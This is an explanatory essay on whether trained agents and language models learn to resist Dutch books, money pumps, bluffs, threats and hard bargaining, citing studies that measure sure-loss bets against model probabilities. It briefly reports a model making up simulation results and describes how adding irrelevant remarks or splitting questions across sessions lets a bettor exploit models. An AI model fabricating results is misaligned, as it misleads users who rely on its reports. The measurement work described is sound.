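# Do Trained Agents Learn to Resist Exploitative Offers Without an Explicit Decision Theory?

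## Exploitative offers, trained agents and what counts as learned resistance

An exploitative offer is a bet, trade, bid or demand that profits from a weakness in how another party makes decisions. Philosophers and economists have studied such offers since at least the 1930s, mostly to argue about which beliefs and preferences are rational. Machines now face such offers too. Programs that learn by trial and error play poker, and language models negotiate prices and give probability estimates that people act on. Developers seldom give these agents a list of offers to refuse. Whether the agents learn to refuse exploitative offers from experience alone depends a good deal on who makes the offer and whether the agent has met anything like it before.

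### Five kinds of exploitation

Suppose an agent assigns a 51% chance to rain tomorrow and a 51% chance to no rain, and will buy bets at those odds. A bookmaker sells it two tickets for 51 cents each, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it does not. The agent spends $1.02 and gets back $1, so it loses two cents whether or not it rains. These tickets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose it money whatever happens. The numbers are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. A Dutch book exploits incoherent beliefs, meaning probabilities that fit no single probability distribution. The encyclopedia traces this use of "incoherent" to the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

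A money pump exploits an agent's preferences in a similar way. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic takes the higher rank when it costs only $500 in salary, but takes the money when the gap is $1,000. The preferences therefore run in a circle, with full preferred to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean exploits this by charging $20 for each swap to a contract the academic likes better. After three swaps the academic holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

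A bluff can exploit an agent even if the agent is consistent. Say a poker pot holds $10 and an opponent with a worthless hand bets another $10. The agent can call and win, or fold and give up the pot. If it folds seven times in ten, the opponent gains $10 in seven cases and loses $10 in three, an average profit of $4 per bluff. Folding less often helps only up to a point, because an agent that always calls will lose more money to strong hands. The bluffer is exploiting a predictable policy, which is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into actions. The agent can defend itself by mixing calls and folds, here in equal parts, so that bluffing is no longer profitable.

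Agents can also be exploited more crudely, through bargaining. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a study of language models as sellers, includes the transcript of a seller with no bargaining training whose goods cost it $18.75. A buyer offers $19.00 and calls this its last offer, although its private notes show that the price is under its budget. The seller accepts, reasoning that $19.00 is above cost and so brings an immediate positive reward. It makes 25 cents, having never approached another buyer with a budget of $40.11. The weakness here is pliability, a readiness to accept whatever terms the other side presses for. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found it in buyers too. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they report that existing models often gave in within the first few turns, revealed their private price limits,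 or exceeded their own budgets to get a deal.

Someone making a threat need not offer anything of value. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a competitor, Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Her only reason to run the advertisements is to make Bob, or the AI agent that decides for him, give in. Suppose Bob's exit is worth $300 to Alice and she always carries out a threat that fails. Threatening is then profitable on average if the agent gives in more than one time in four. Alice is exploiting the agent's willingness to give in, yet giving in may well be the cheaper choice on each occasion, considered by itself.

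Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, stresses that the exploiter in a Dutch book or money pump must know no more than the agent, since a better-informed party can profit from anybody. The agent must also decide on the offers one at a time, because someone who looked at the whole package of bets would see the sure loss and decline. Philosophers dispute how far foresight and planning protect an agent. Language models often do decide one at a time, because different users question them in separate sessions with no shared memory. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, copied that arrangement when they measured how much a bettor could be sure of winning against the probabilities that models state.

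### How agents and language models learn

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm makes the choices that led to reward more likely, until the thermostat's policy, its way of choosing actions, amounts to "on below 70, off otherwise", though nobody programmed that rule. In larger problems the policy is a neural network, and it may not contain any rule that a person could identify.

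The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over a whole episode, such as a hand of poker or a negotiation. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a factor of zero makes the agent entirely myopic, so that only the immediate reward counts. Such an agent would be vulnerable to the dean's three swaps, which work on somebody who assesses each trade as if it were the last.

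If the task involves an opponent, training has to supply one. In self-play, the agent plays against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also counts play against its past versions. The opponent improves as the agent does, and self-play has produced strategies better than human experts' in Go, chess and poker. One predictable limitation is that the agent gets practice defending only the weaknesses its copies happen to find.

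A language model has a longer training history before it sees an offer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such history, every stage of which the Allen Institute for AI has published. The model first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Next came instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. In Lambert's example, a model without instruction tuning may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, while a model with it answers Paris. Preference tuning then moved the model toward the better of two answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on checkable results, in which the model attempted problems in mathematics, code and other subjects and was rewarded for success, judged by an automatic check where possible.

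Each stage might teach something about bad offers, so it is hard to tell which one taught a model to resist them. The text of the first stage very probably includes explanations of Dutch books and many stories about swindlers, so a model may turn down a crooked bet because it has absorbed a description of one. That knowledge is useful, but the model did not learn it from losses. The later stages may supply less experience of losing than one would expect. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic form of preference tuning, usually treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. A model with only that training has never received less reward for its sixth message because of a concession in its second. Liu and colleagues instead trained on whole negotiations and computed the reward from the final price.

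### Where a decision theory could come in

An explicit decision theory here means a stated procedure for deciding which offers to accept. The standard one is expected-utility maximisation, which assigns every outcome a number, weights the numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest total. An agent that did this with one coherent set of probabilities and one fixed utility function would have neither the 51% beliefs nor the circular preferences of the examples above. For bluffs, the counterpart is an equilibrium solver, a program that computes how often to call and to fold so that no opponent can gain by changing strategy.

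A designer could commit an agent never to give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with their own proposal, which gives the agent a second, harmless thing to protect, so that an opponent can threaten to burn $100 instead of spending it on advertisements. Some bargaining systems have also had built-in procedures, and Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a fixed formula generates the price offers and the language model serves as the interface. If such a system holds out for a good price, it does so because of the formula.

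This distinction is less clear than it seems, because choosing a policy to maximise expected reward is itself an instance of maximising expected utility, as *Reinforcement Learning* observes. A sceptic could therefore reply that every agent trained by reward has had a decision theory from the start. But the designers stated a target for the training algorithm, and the finished agent is a network that did well by that target in the situations it trained on. Nothing guarantees that it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser when it is offered a bet or trade unlike any of them.

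Training methods differ in how much game theory they contain. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes this range for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and some information is hidden.

- Naive self-play is the plain, reward-following end. The agent shifts its policy toward whatever earned more against its current self. In a game like rock-paper-scissors this can go round in circles, since each adjustment invites a new counter.
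- Regularised policy-gradient methods also follow reward, but they limit how far the policy moves at each update and encourage some randomness, which can damp the circling.
- Fictitious play borrows more from game theory. Each round trains a best response (the policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent) to the average of all earlier policies.
- Double oracle trains each new best response against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones, so it has to solve a small game at every round.
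- Counterfactual regret minimisation works at every decision point to reduce regret, the shortfall against what other actions would have earned. The average of the resulting strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

An agent from anywhere on this scale may be a network with no solver inside it. But if an agent trained with fictitious play withstands bluffs, a theorem about fictitious play partly explains why. Success with naive self-play is better evidence of what an agent can learn from experience alone.

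### Learned resistance and three tests

Learned resistance is a fall in an agent's losses to exploiters that comes from training on outcomes rather than from a built-in rule, a solver or an instruction. To show it, an experimenter has to compare the same agent before and after training, under the same prompt. The experimenter also has to check how the agent responds to good offers, because an agent can avoid exploitation by refusing every offer, without learning to tell good ones from bad. An agent that refuses every bet can't be Dutch-booked, and a seller who refuses every bid never accepts a bad one.

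The easiest test uses the same exploiter the agent met in training. A seller that has bargained thousands of times with a buyer who always says "last offer" should eventually stop conceding to that buyer. If it still concedes, training has failed to teach the behavior it rewarded. A seller that holds firm may have learned something about bargaining, or only the habits of one buyer.

The experimenter can separate those possibilities by freezing the agent and optimising a new opponent solely to beat it. In small enough games, a computer can find the strongest such opponent exactly, and that opponent's average winnings are the agent's exploitability. In larger games and in free conversation, the experimenter can only search for strong opponents. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because a longer search might have found one.

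Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against one seller model and then tested it on stronger sellers and on sellers with hostile personas. These sellers were new to the buyer, but nobody had optimised them against it. Good results against them are therefore evidence that the skill carries over to other counterparts, but not that the buyer could withstand a seller trained to find its weak points.

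The hardest test exposes an agent to a different kind of exploitation from the one it was trained to resist. For example, an agent trained to hold its price might face a Dutch book or a threat. Success would suggest that training had produced something like the general protection that a decision theory is supposed to give. There is reason to doubt that an agent would succeed, because these weaknesses have so little in common. Practice at refusing low bids does not obviously help a model notice that the probabilities it assigns to rain and no rain add up to 102%. Success would also be harder to interpret in a language model, because its pretraining text may have included a kind of exploitation that its reward training did not.

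Many experiments instead report an average score, such as mean reward, win rate or forecasting accuracy. A better average doesn't by itself show that an agent passes any of these tests, because the average depends on which opponents and questions were in the sample, while an exploiter deliberately picks the worst case. For example, an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random breaks even in the long run against any opponent. Training it against a crowd that plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each might turn it into an agent that always plays rock. Its average would rise from 0 to 0.4 points a game, but an opponent who plays paper would now beat it every time. Rudolph and colleagues similarly distrust head-to-head results, because when strategies beat each other in a circle, a win over one opponent is a poor guide to strength against another. An agent can fail even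 the mildest test while its average rises, as when a seller earns more from generous buyers but still gives in to the buyer who makes the last offer.

The same gap exists for beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent, however badly the forecast turns out. An incoherent forecaster can also be more accurate than a coherent one. On a fair coin, a forecaster who gives heads and tails 51% each has an average squared error of 0.2501, almost the best possible, while one who gives heads 90% and tails 10% has an error of 0.41. The bookmaker can make a sure profit only from the more accurate forecaster, at two cents a flip.

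## The argument that experience should remove exploitability

An agent trained by reward should stop taking bad offers without being told to, because they reduce its reward. AI researchers have debated versions of this idea for nearly two decades. In an early version, *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or others can exploit it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes a version in which a sufficiently advanced agent sees that it would lose reward to a money pump in some situations, and so has an incentive to become an expected-utility maximiser.

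Put as a claim about reinforcement learning, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent earns less reward when someone exploits it.
2. Exploiters turn up during training.
3. The learning algorithm can trace the loss to the choice that caused it.
4. What the agent learns from these losses carries over to offers it has not seen.
5. Therefore training removes exploitability.

A seller that bargains thousands of times with one tough buyer, and whose reward is the final price, easily meets the first three conditions, but they are much harder to meet in the case of money pumps.

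### Losses too small to learn from

Gustafsson holds that any payment, however small, for something the agent could have kept for free shows that its preferences are flawed. For a learning algorithm, though, the size of the loss matters a great deal. Suppose a pump takes one cent per cycle from a trading agent whose profit per episode has a standard deviation of $20 for unrelated reasons. An experimenter comparing average profits with and without the pump would need about eight million episodes of each before the standard error of the difference fell to one cent. A learner that can predict most of the other variation needs far fewer, but a one-cent loss is still likely to be among the last things that training fixes.

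*AI prediction case study 5* makes a similar point by comparing AIs with people, who fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't usually lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI that could keep its losses similarly small would be under little pressure to become fully rational. A committed expected-utility maximiser would find even those losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to see them that way.

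An agent with circular preferences does not always lose money. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes a hypothetical agent whose circular preferences are so slight that it would not pay even the smallest available price for any swap, though it would trade around the circle for free any number of times. An exploiter could instead ask for a tiny chance of a payment, but there is a limit to how small a probability anyone can physically generate. The post concedes that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among the options.

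Reward may also measure something other than the agent's losses to an exploiter. *Absolutist AI* discusses agents trained to respect absolute constraints, with a reward that depends on more than the value of outcomes. If a designer rewards an agent for keeping every promise whatever the expense, someone can use those promises to drain its budget without lowering its reward. Training can even teach an agent to give in to threats, since refusing may reduce its reward more than giving in does.

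### Exploiters who never turn up

An agent that learns to run a thermostat has no trading partner. If its network happened to encode circular preferences over job contracts, those preferences would never cause a loss, so training would not select against them.

Even agents that do trade may rarely encounter a money pump. The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* says that people demonstrably have intransitive preferences, but that months of thought had not turned up one convincing case of somebody pumping them. Readers suggested habitual gamblers, who may be paying for excitement, and people who take out a payday loan every month for decades. One described an acquaintance who kept buying game consoles and selling them at a loss to pay the rent. That comes close to a money pump, though another reader attributed it to extreme impatience.

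Another reader attributed the shortage to the effort of finding a cycle to exploit, since the victim may notice and change after a few rounds. Five rounds at a cent each bring in five cents, which doesn't justify much searching. Markets may also offer some protection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competition protects people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, presumably because rival dealers undercut each other.

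These protections look weaker for software. Copies of a language model share the same weaknesses, so a search for them that would never be profitable against one person might be profitable against a million identical agents. A copy with no memory of earlier sessions can't notice that it is repeating the same trades. The reader who pointed out that searching takes effort also thought that a hostile AI could find preference loops faster than people could fix them, though it would probably have better ways to gain an advantage. This is a problem for the argument from experience, because pumps could be too rare in training for agents to learn from them and still be profitable after release.

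### Blaming the right choice and learning the right lesson

The loss from a money pump is hard to notice because the agent regards every swap as an improvement. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* remarks that being pumped must feel like a series of gratifying transactions. In the earlier example, the academic buys three swaps from the dean. If the reward judges each swap separately by the academic's own preferences, training will reinforce all three. A reward based on the final contract and the money left does reflect the loss, and with enough repetition the algorithm can learn which choices led to it. But this only works if the whole cycle falls within one episode. If three users each make one swap with a model in separate conversations, the model doesn't end up worse off by its own preferences in any of them.

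If the algorithm does learn to refuse the dean, it could have learned any of several rules that earn the same reward: refuse this dean, never take back a contract once given up, stop after two swaps, or rank the contracts consistently. Only the last resembles coherence, but all four fit the training data equally well. They can lead to different choices when the offers change. If the university doubles the full professor's salary, an agent that never takes back an old contract will turn down a good deal. Even an agent that ranks contracts consistently may still have circular preferences about coffee. Gustafsson describes a drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two to three, but who can taste a difference of two lumps and prefers three to one.

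The conclusion that training *removes* exploitability would be too strong even if all the premises held. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that for many utility functions, it is computationally intractable to choose in a way that fully satisfies the axioms. For example, an agent might prefer road networks that allow a short enough tour of every city, but checking whether a network does so can take an impractical amount of computation. Such an agent has to approximate, and training puts little pressure on it to improve the approximation where offers are rare. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that training should reduce losses that are large, frequent and traceable.

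### One set of contracts, three agents

How the agent reasons about a series of offers also matters. In Gustafsson's standard money pump, the academic starts with the full professorship. The dean offers to swap it for the assistant contract at no charge, then the assistant contract for the associate one, also at no charge, and finally the associate contract for the full one for $20. A refusal ends the bargaining.

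A short-sighted agent, judging each offer by itself, accepts all three and loses $20. A foresighted agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It knows it would accept that offer, so accepting the second would leave it a full professor with $20 less. It prefers the assistant contract to that, so it stops after the first swap and pays nothing. A resolute agent, which makes a plan and sticks to it, can decide at the start to keep the full professorship and turn the dean down.

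Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this pump and responds with the Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean asks for money first. The dean offers to go away for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to swap the full contract for the associate one, and if the academic refuses that too, for the assistant one. The foresighted agent again reasons backward from the last offer. It would accept the assistant contract if it reached that offer, so the middle offer is really a choice between associate and assistant, and it would take associate. The opening offer is therefore a choice between paying $20 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate, and the agent pays. If the agent's preferences are robust to small changes in money, a longer version of the pump can extract more than $1,000,000.

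The short-sighted agent does well here. It won't pay for what it already has, it turns down the associate contract, and it accepts the assistant contract for free. The resolute agent refuses all three offers, although it prefers the assistant contract to what it holds.

| Agent | Standard pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Full professor, $20 poorer | Assistant professor, pays nothing |
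| Foresighted | Assistant professor, pays nothing | Full professor, $20 poorer |
| Resolute | Full professor, pays nothing | Full professor, pays nothing |

All three agents have the same circular preferences throughout. Learning foresight from the standard pump would give an agent the habit that the upfront pump exploits.

### Gustafsson's defence of the axioms

Gustafsson uses pumps to argue that rational preferences must follow expected utility theory, which rests on four axioms:

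- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- **Continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, the agent prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other such gamble.

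The book constructs pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence. Against agents that violate continuity, it constructs only something close to a pump. Such an agent might pay a dollar to escape a risk no matter how small the risk is, so the exploiter gets the dollar in exchange for a tiny chance of having to give something up.

Resolute choice threatens this project because an agent that sticks to its plan can keep both its odd preferences and its money. Gustafsson replies that an agent which follows the plan while preferring to deviate is irrationally choosing against its own preference. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, it has given up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. The agent might also care about not being pumped for its own sake. But by the time it faces the tempting offer, it may have already lost the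 chance to keep the original contract for free, and Gustafsson regards caring about that lost chance as a sunk-cost error. The agent might also bind itself to the plan in advance, but the original problem did not include that option, and an exploiter could charge enough for it to make it unattractive.

These replies have some force as philosophy but less bearing on training, because the algorithm rewards a profitable refusal whether or not a philosopher would call it irrational. A network may accept the assistant contract whenever somebody offers it on its own, but refuse it in the dean's office and so keep its $20. The reply about changed preferences does apply to training, which might also protect an agent by removing the cycle from its preferences. Gustafsson comments that people who revise their preferences to avoid a pump seem to have learned its lesson. To tell whether an agent has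 lost the cycle or only learned to refuse, an experimenter would have to examine its preferences as well as its losses.

### Incomplete preferences and remembered offers

Completeness is the most important of the four axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for the others assume it. An agent violates completeness if it has a *preferential gap*, a pair of options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Suppose an agent has a gap between an apple and an orange, and a one-cent difference doesn't make it prefer either. It swaps its apple for the orange, then gives back the orange and pays a cent to recover the apple. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with the same apple and one cent less.

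*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of preferences that no utility function can describe. Someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so pepperoni could not have a higher utility than mushroom.

The agent with the apple could have kept the orange, so this pump doesn't force it to lose anything. Gustafsson therefore designs a longer one, in which a cautious agent pays at the start because it can't rule out making later choices that leave it worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* summarises it, the pump relies on assumptions about how agents may choose over a series of offers, and an agent can escape by never accepting something it likes less than an option it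 turned down earlier. Having given up a free apple, it won't pay a cent to get the apple back, and it can keep the orange without acting against any preference. In the longer pump, it has no reason to pay at the start because it can trust itself not to make the bad choices later.

Gustafsson argues against rules of this kind in his book. He says that only the options still available should guide a choice, so the earlier chance to get the apple for free shouldn't count. If the agent doesn't prefer the orange, paying the cent may not be irrational. But a trained agent only needs the habit of not paying, and a reward that falls with each cent lost will favour that habit. The agent must also remember what it turned down, which a model cannot do if it meets each offer in a new session.

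Petersen developed the idea into a formal choice rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which separates two standards. An *unexploitable* agent has preferences that never compel it to accept a sure loss. The stricter standard is that of an *opportunist* agent, which never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Critics worry that an agent following such a rule will end up acting as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences, an effect known as trammelling. A commenter on the paper objected that the rule just makes all the trammelling happen at the first step. If that is right, an agent with incomplete preferences could appear to have complete ones to anyone who saw only its trades.

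Another reply is that real agents may not know which offers are coming. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears and pears to oranges, but has a preferential gap between apples and oranges. It is offered an apple or an orange and takes the orange. It then pays a cent to swap the orange for a pear and another cent to swap the pear for an apple, which it could have had for free at the start. It would have taken the apple if it had known the later offers were coming. Since it didn't, Thornley's rule can protect it only by making it refuse the pear, even though it prefers the pear to the orange it holds.

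The problem here is that the agent's preferences among apples, pears and oranges are not transitive. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has, the rule never makes it refuse an offer it prefers, even if every offer is a surprise. If it preferred the new offer to its current holding, and some rejected option to the new offer, it would also prefer the rejected option to its current holding, so the rule would already have stopped it from taking that holding. Surprise offers therefore create pressure in training to make preferences transitive, but no comparable pressure to make them complete. This fits the observation in *Absolutist AI* that agents with incomplete preferences *may* choose a plan that is worse by their own standards, though nobody has shown that they must.

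### Two separate findings

An agent that never loses money to a money pump may still have incoherent preferences. The resolute academic has circular preferences but keeps the $20, and the agent that remembers the apple has gaps in its preferences but keeps its cent. An experimenter who tracked only their money could mistake either for an expected-utility maximiser.

Coherent preferences also do not guarantee that an agent will resist exploitation. Gustafsson imagines an endless series of offers, each adding a little more money, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a penalty. An agent that simply prefers more money to less has coherent preferences, but if it is short-sighted, it will accept every offer and lose money. Nobody can run an endless series, but ordinary exploiters don't need one, because a coherent agent can still believe a false "last offer" or fold too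 often against bluffs.

Coherence is also easy to claim after the fact. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that some utility function fits almost any behaviour, including that of an "agent" that does nothing. A reader of *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* pointed out that one can always say the victim enjoys being pumped. Gustafsson rules out this explanation by treating two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to care about the difference. Experimenters need a similar rule, fixed before the trial, so that a full professorship counts as the same contract before and after the swaps. They can then count the cycles in an agent's choices and test separately whether anyone can make money from those cycles.

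## Sure-loss bets against language models' probabilities

Exploitability is easiest to test in an agent's probabilities, because a computer can find the best possible bets against them. The method rests on a theorem that de Finetti published in 1937. It concerns an agent that sets a price for a $1 ticket on each event in a finite list, where the logical relations between the events are known. The prices fit a single probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a profit.

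If the prices come from a probability distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can win in every case. The other half of the proof shows that for any other prices, some combination does win in every case. Each list of prices can be treated as a point in space, and the lists that come from a probability distribution form a solid shape with flat faces and no dents. A flat surface can always separate this shape from a point outside it, and the equation of that surface gives the stakes for a winning set of bets.

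### Measuring the sure loss

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the arbitrage profit, the most that a bettor can be sure of winning per unit staked, an approach that Andrews had earlier proposed for preferences as well as probabilities. Let pᵢ be the agent's probability for event i, and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. Each bet costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢMᵢⱼ, so the arbitrage profit is

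max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses the stakes that give the largest profit in the worst outcome. The cap on total stakes keeps that profit from growing without limit. Stakes are the face values of the tickets, not their prices, so the forecaster who gave 51% to rain and 51% to no rain loses one cent per dollar staked, or two cents on two $1 tickets. The arbitrage profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any one probability. The rain forecaster could become coherent by lowering both probabilities by one percentage point.

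Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with an especially incoherent set of answers about a stock's return on the next day. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. At prices set by these probabilities, a bettor can trade tickets that each pay a third of a unit if the return lands in their range, buying one for each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and selling one for the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in the wide range, the bettor collects on one narrow ticket and pays out the same amount on the wide one. Otherwise no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011 in either case.

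A linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly, finds these stakes. The arbitrage profit is therefore what a bettor with newly optimised stakes would win, which makes it a demanding test. The test covers only the listed events, and adding events can raise the profit but never lower it.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar gave each model the previous 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the possible next-day returns into four ranges. These ranges define 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "below 0" or "not between 0 and 1". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. The main comparison covered 15 models and 100 combinations of a stock and a date, all from the second half of 2025.

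GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, did best. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked against it. The profit was at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1% on six. Rounding can't explain these profits, because the models answered to four decimal places, which adds at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, giving the bettor an average guaranteed profit of 0.1994 per unit staked.

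The other 13 models fell between these two. They include Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newest models in the sample were easier to catch in sure-loss bets than the older, open GPT-OSS-120B, although the arithmetic is trivial for all of them. This doesn't prove that coherence has declined. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for their detailed experiments because it looked unusually coherent in early trials, and they ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may have limited some models' reasoning more than others'. But if general training steadily removed sure losses, the newest models should have been at the bottom of the range, and they were not.

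General ability seems to help somewhat. The models' ranking by coherence closely matched their ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence varied far more than accuracy. Arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100 between the best and worst models, while their average squared forecasting errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

### What raises and lowers the profit

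The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B alone. Andrews and Sarkar first added questions that linked two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day, and the average profit rose by 0.0024. A longer list of events could by itself have raised the profit, so they also compared lists of equal length. The more closely linked questions still produced more incoherence, by 0.001 per unit staked for events linking two stocks and 0.002 for events linking two days.

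Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers inserted a note from the person asking before the question, for example that the person had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised the bettor's profit, one of them about tenfold. The notes that raised it most were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a remark about feeling optimistic. A bettor could exploit this by adding a cheerful note to one question and leaving it out of another.

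Giving the model useful information did not reliably help either. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but adding a news headline about the company raised it substantially, as did telling the model to count those returns itself and start from the proportions. Averaging several answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical across five attempts, so most of the incoherence was systematic rather than random variation between runs.

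The profit shrank to about the size of rounding error when the model answered all 14 questions in one prompt. The model could evidently produce coherent probabilities when it saw the related questions together, but it did not when it saw them one at a time.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same contrast with questions about politics, markets and technology. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios. Ten paired an event with its negation, ten asked about a series of thresholds, and ten worded the same event in two ways. When the models answered in separate chats, their probabilities allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and scenario type. When they answered in a single dialogue, this fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

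Some of the errors were large. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. At those prices, a bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the first claim is true for 60 cents, and sell a similar ticket on the second for 80 cents. The bettor would keep the 20-cent difference whatever happened, because the payouts would cancel if Russia controlled 75% or more, and neither ticket would pay if it controlled less than 70%. If it controlled at least 70% but less than 75%, the bettor would win another dollar.

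The violation rates are harder to interpret than the arbitrage profits. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, however small, and each threshold scenario had six probabilities that could fall out of order. At least one pair they treated as equivalent may not be, since a court can block a rule without striking it down. The drop within a single dialogue is too large for these problems to explain, but it offers little protection against an exploiter, who can open a new chat for each question.

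### Dutch books over time

A forecaster can be coherent at every moment and still lose to bets spread over time. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a drug works, and that a coming trial is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the trial succeeds the agent will say 70%, and if it fails, 30%. On average the agent will say 50%, which doesn't match its current 60%. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, describe how a bookmaker can exploit such a mismatch with three trades:

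1. Before the trial, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the drug works.
2. At the same time, the bookmaker buys a contract from the agent for $50. It pays $100 multiplied by whatever probability the agent gives after the trial.
3. After the trial, the bookmaker buys a $100 ticket on the drug from the agent at the new price, which is $70 or $30.

The agent considers every price fair. What it receives for the last ticket equals what it owes on the contract, and the two drug tickets cancel out. But it paid $60 at the start and received $50, so it loses $10 whether or not the drug works.

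Reason and colleagues also prove how large the sure loss can be. Let D be the largest gap, over all events, between the agent's current probability and the average of its expected future probabilities. If the agent must always have enough money to cover the contracts it has sold, the largest possible sure loss is D/(1 + D) of its starting wealth. Here D is 0.1, so an agent with $110 can lose at most $10. This maximum is zero only if the agent's current and expected future predictions agree.

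They tested a related measure of incoherence on statistical models and on networks for tabular data, but not on language models. One version or another of TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables, had the lowest error on seven of eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a standard approximation to Bayesian updating, which was usually less accurate. A model can therefore learn to predict well without learning to update consistently.

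Filbry and colleagues measured how far language models' belief updates strayed from Bayes' rule, but did not construct bets. In one problem, Gemma 4 31B had to identify a fictional protein from one measurement and all the relevant probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, it gave the two remaining candidates 64% and 36%, when the correct figures were 97% and 3%. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct figures. Across the simpler problems, models with reasoning stayed close to the correct answer however many measurements they had received. Harder problems required simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code.

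### Why learning to predict is not enough

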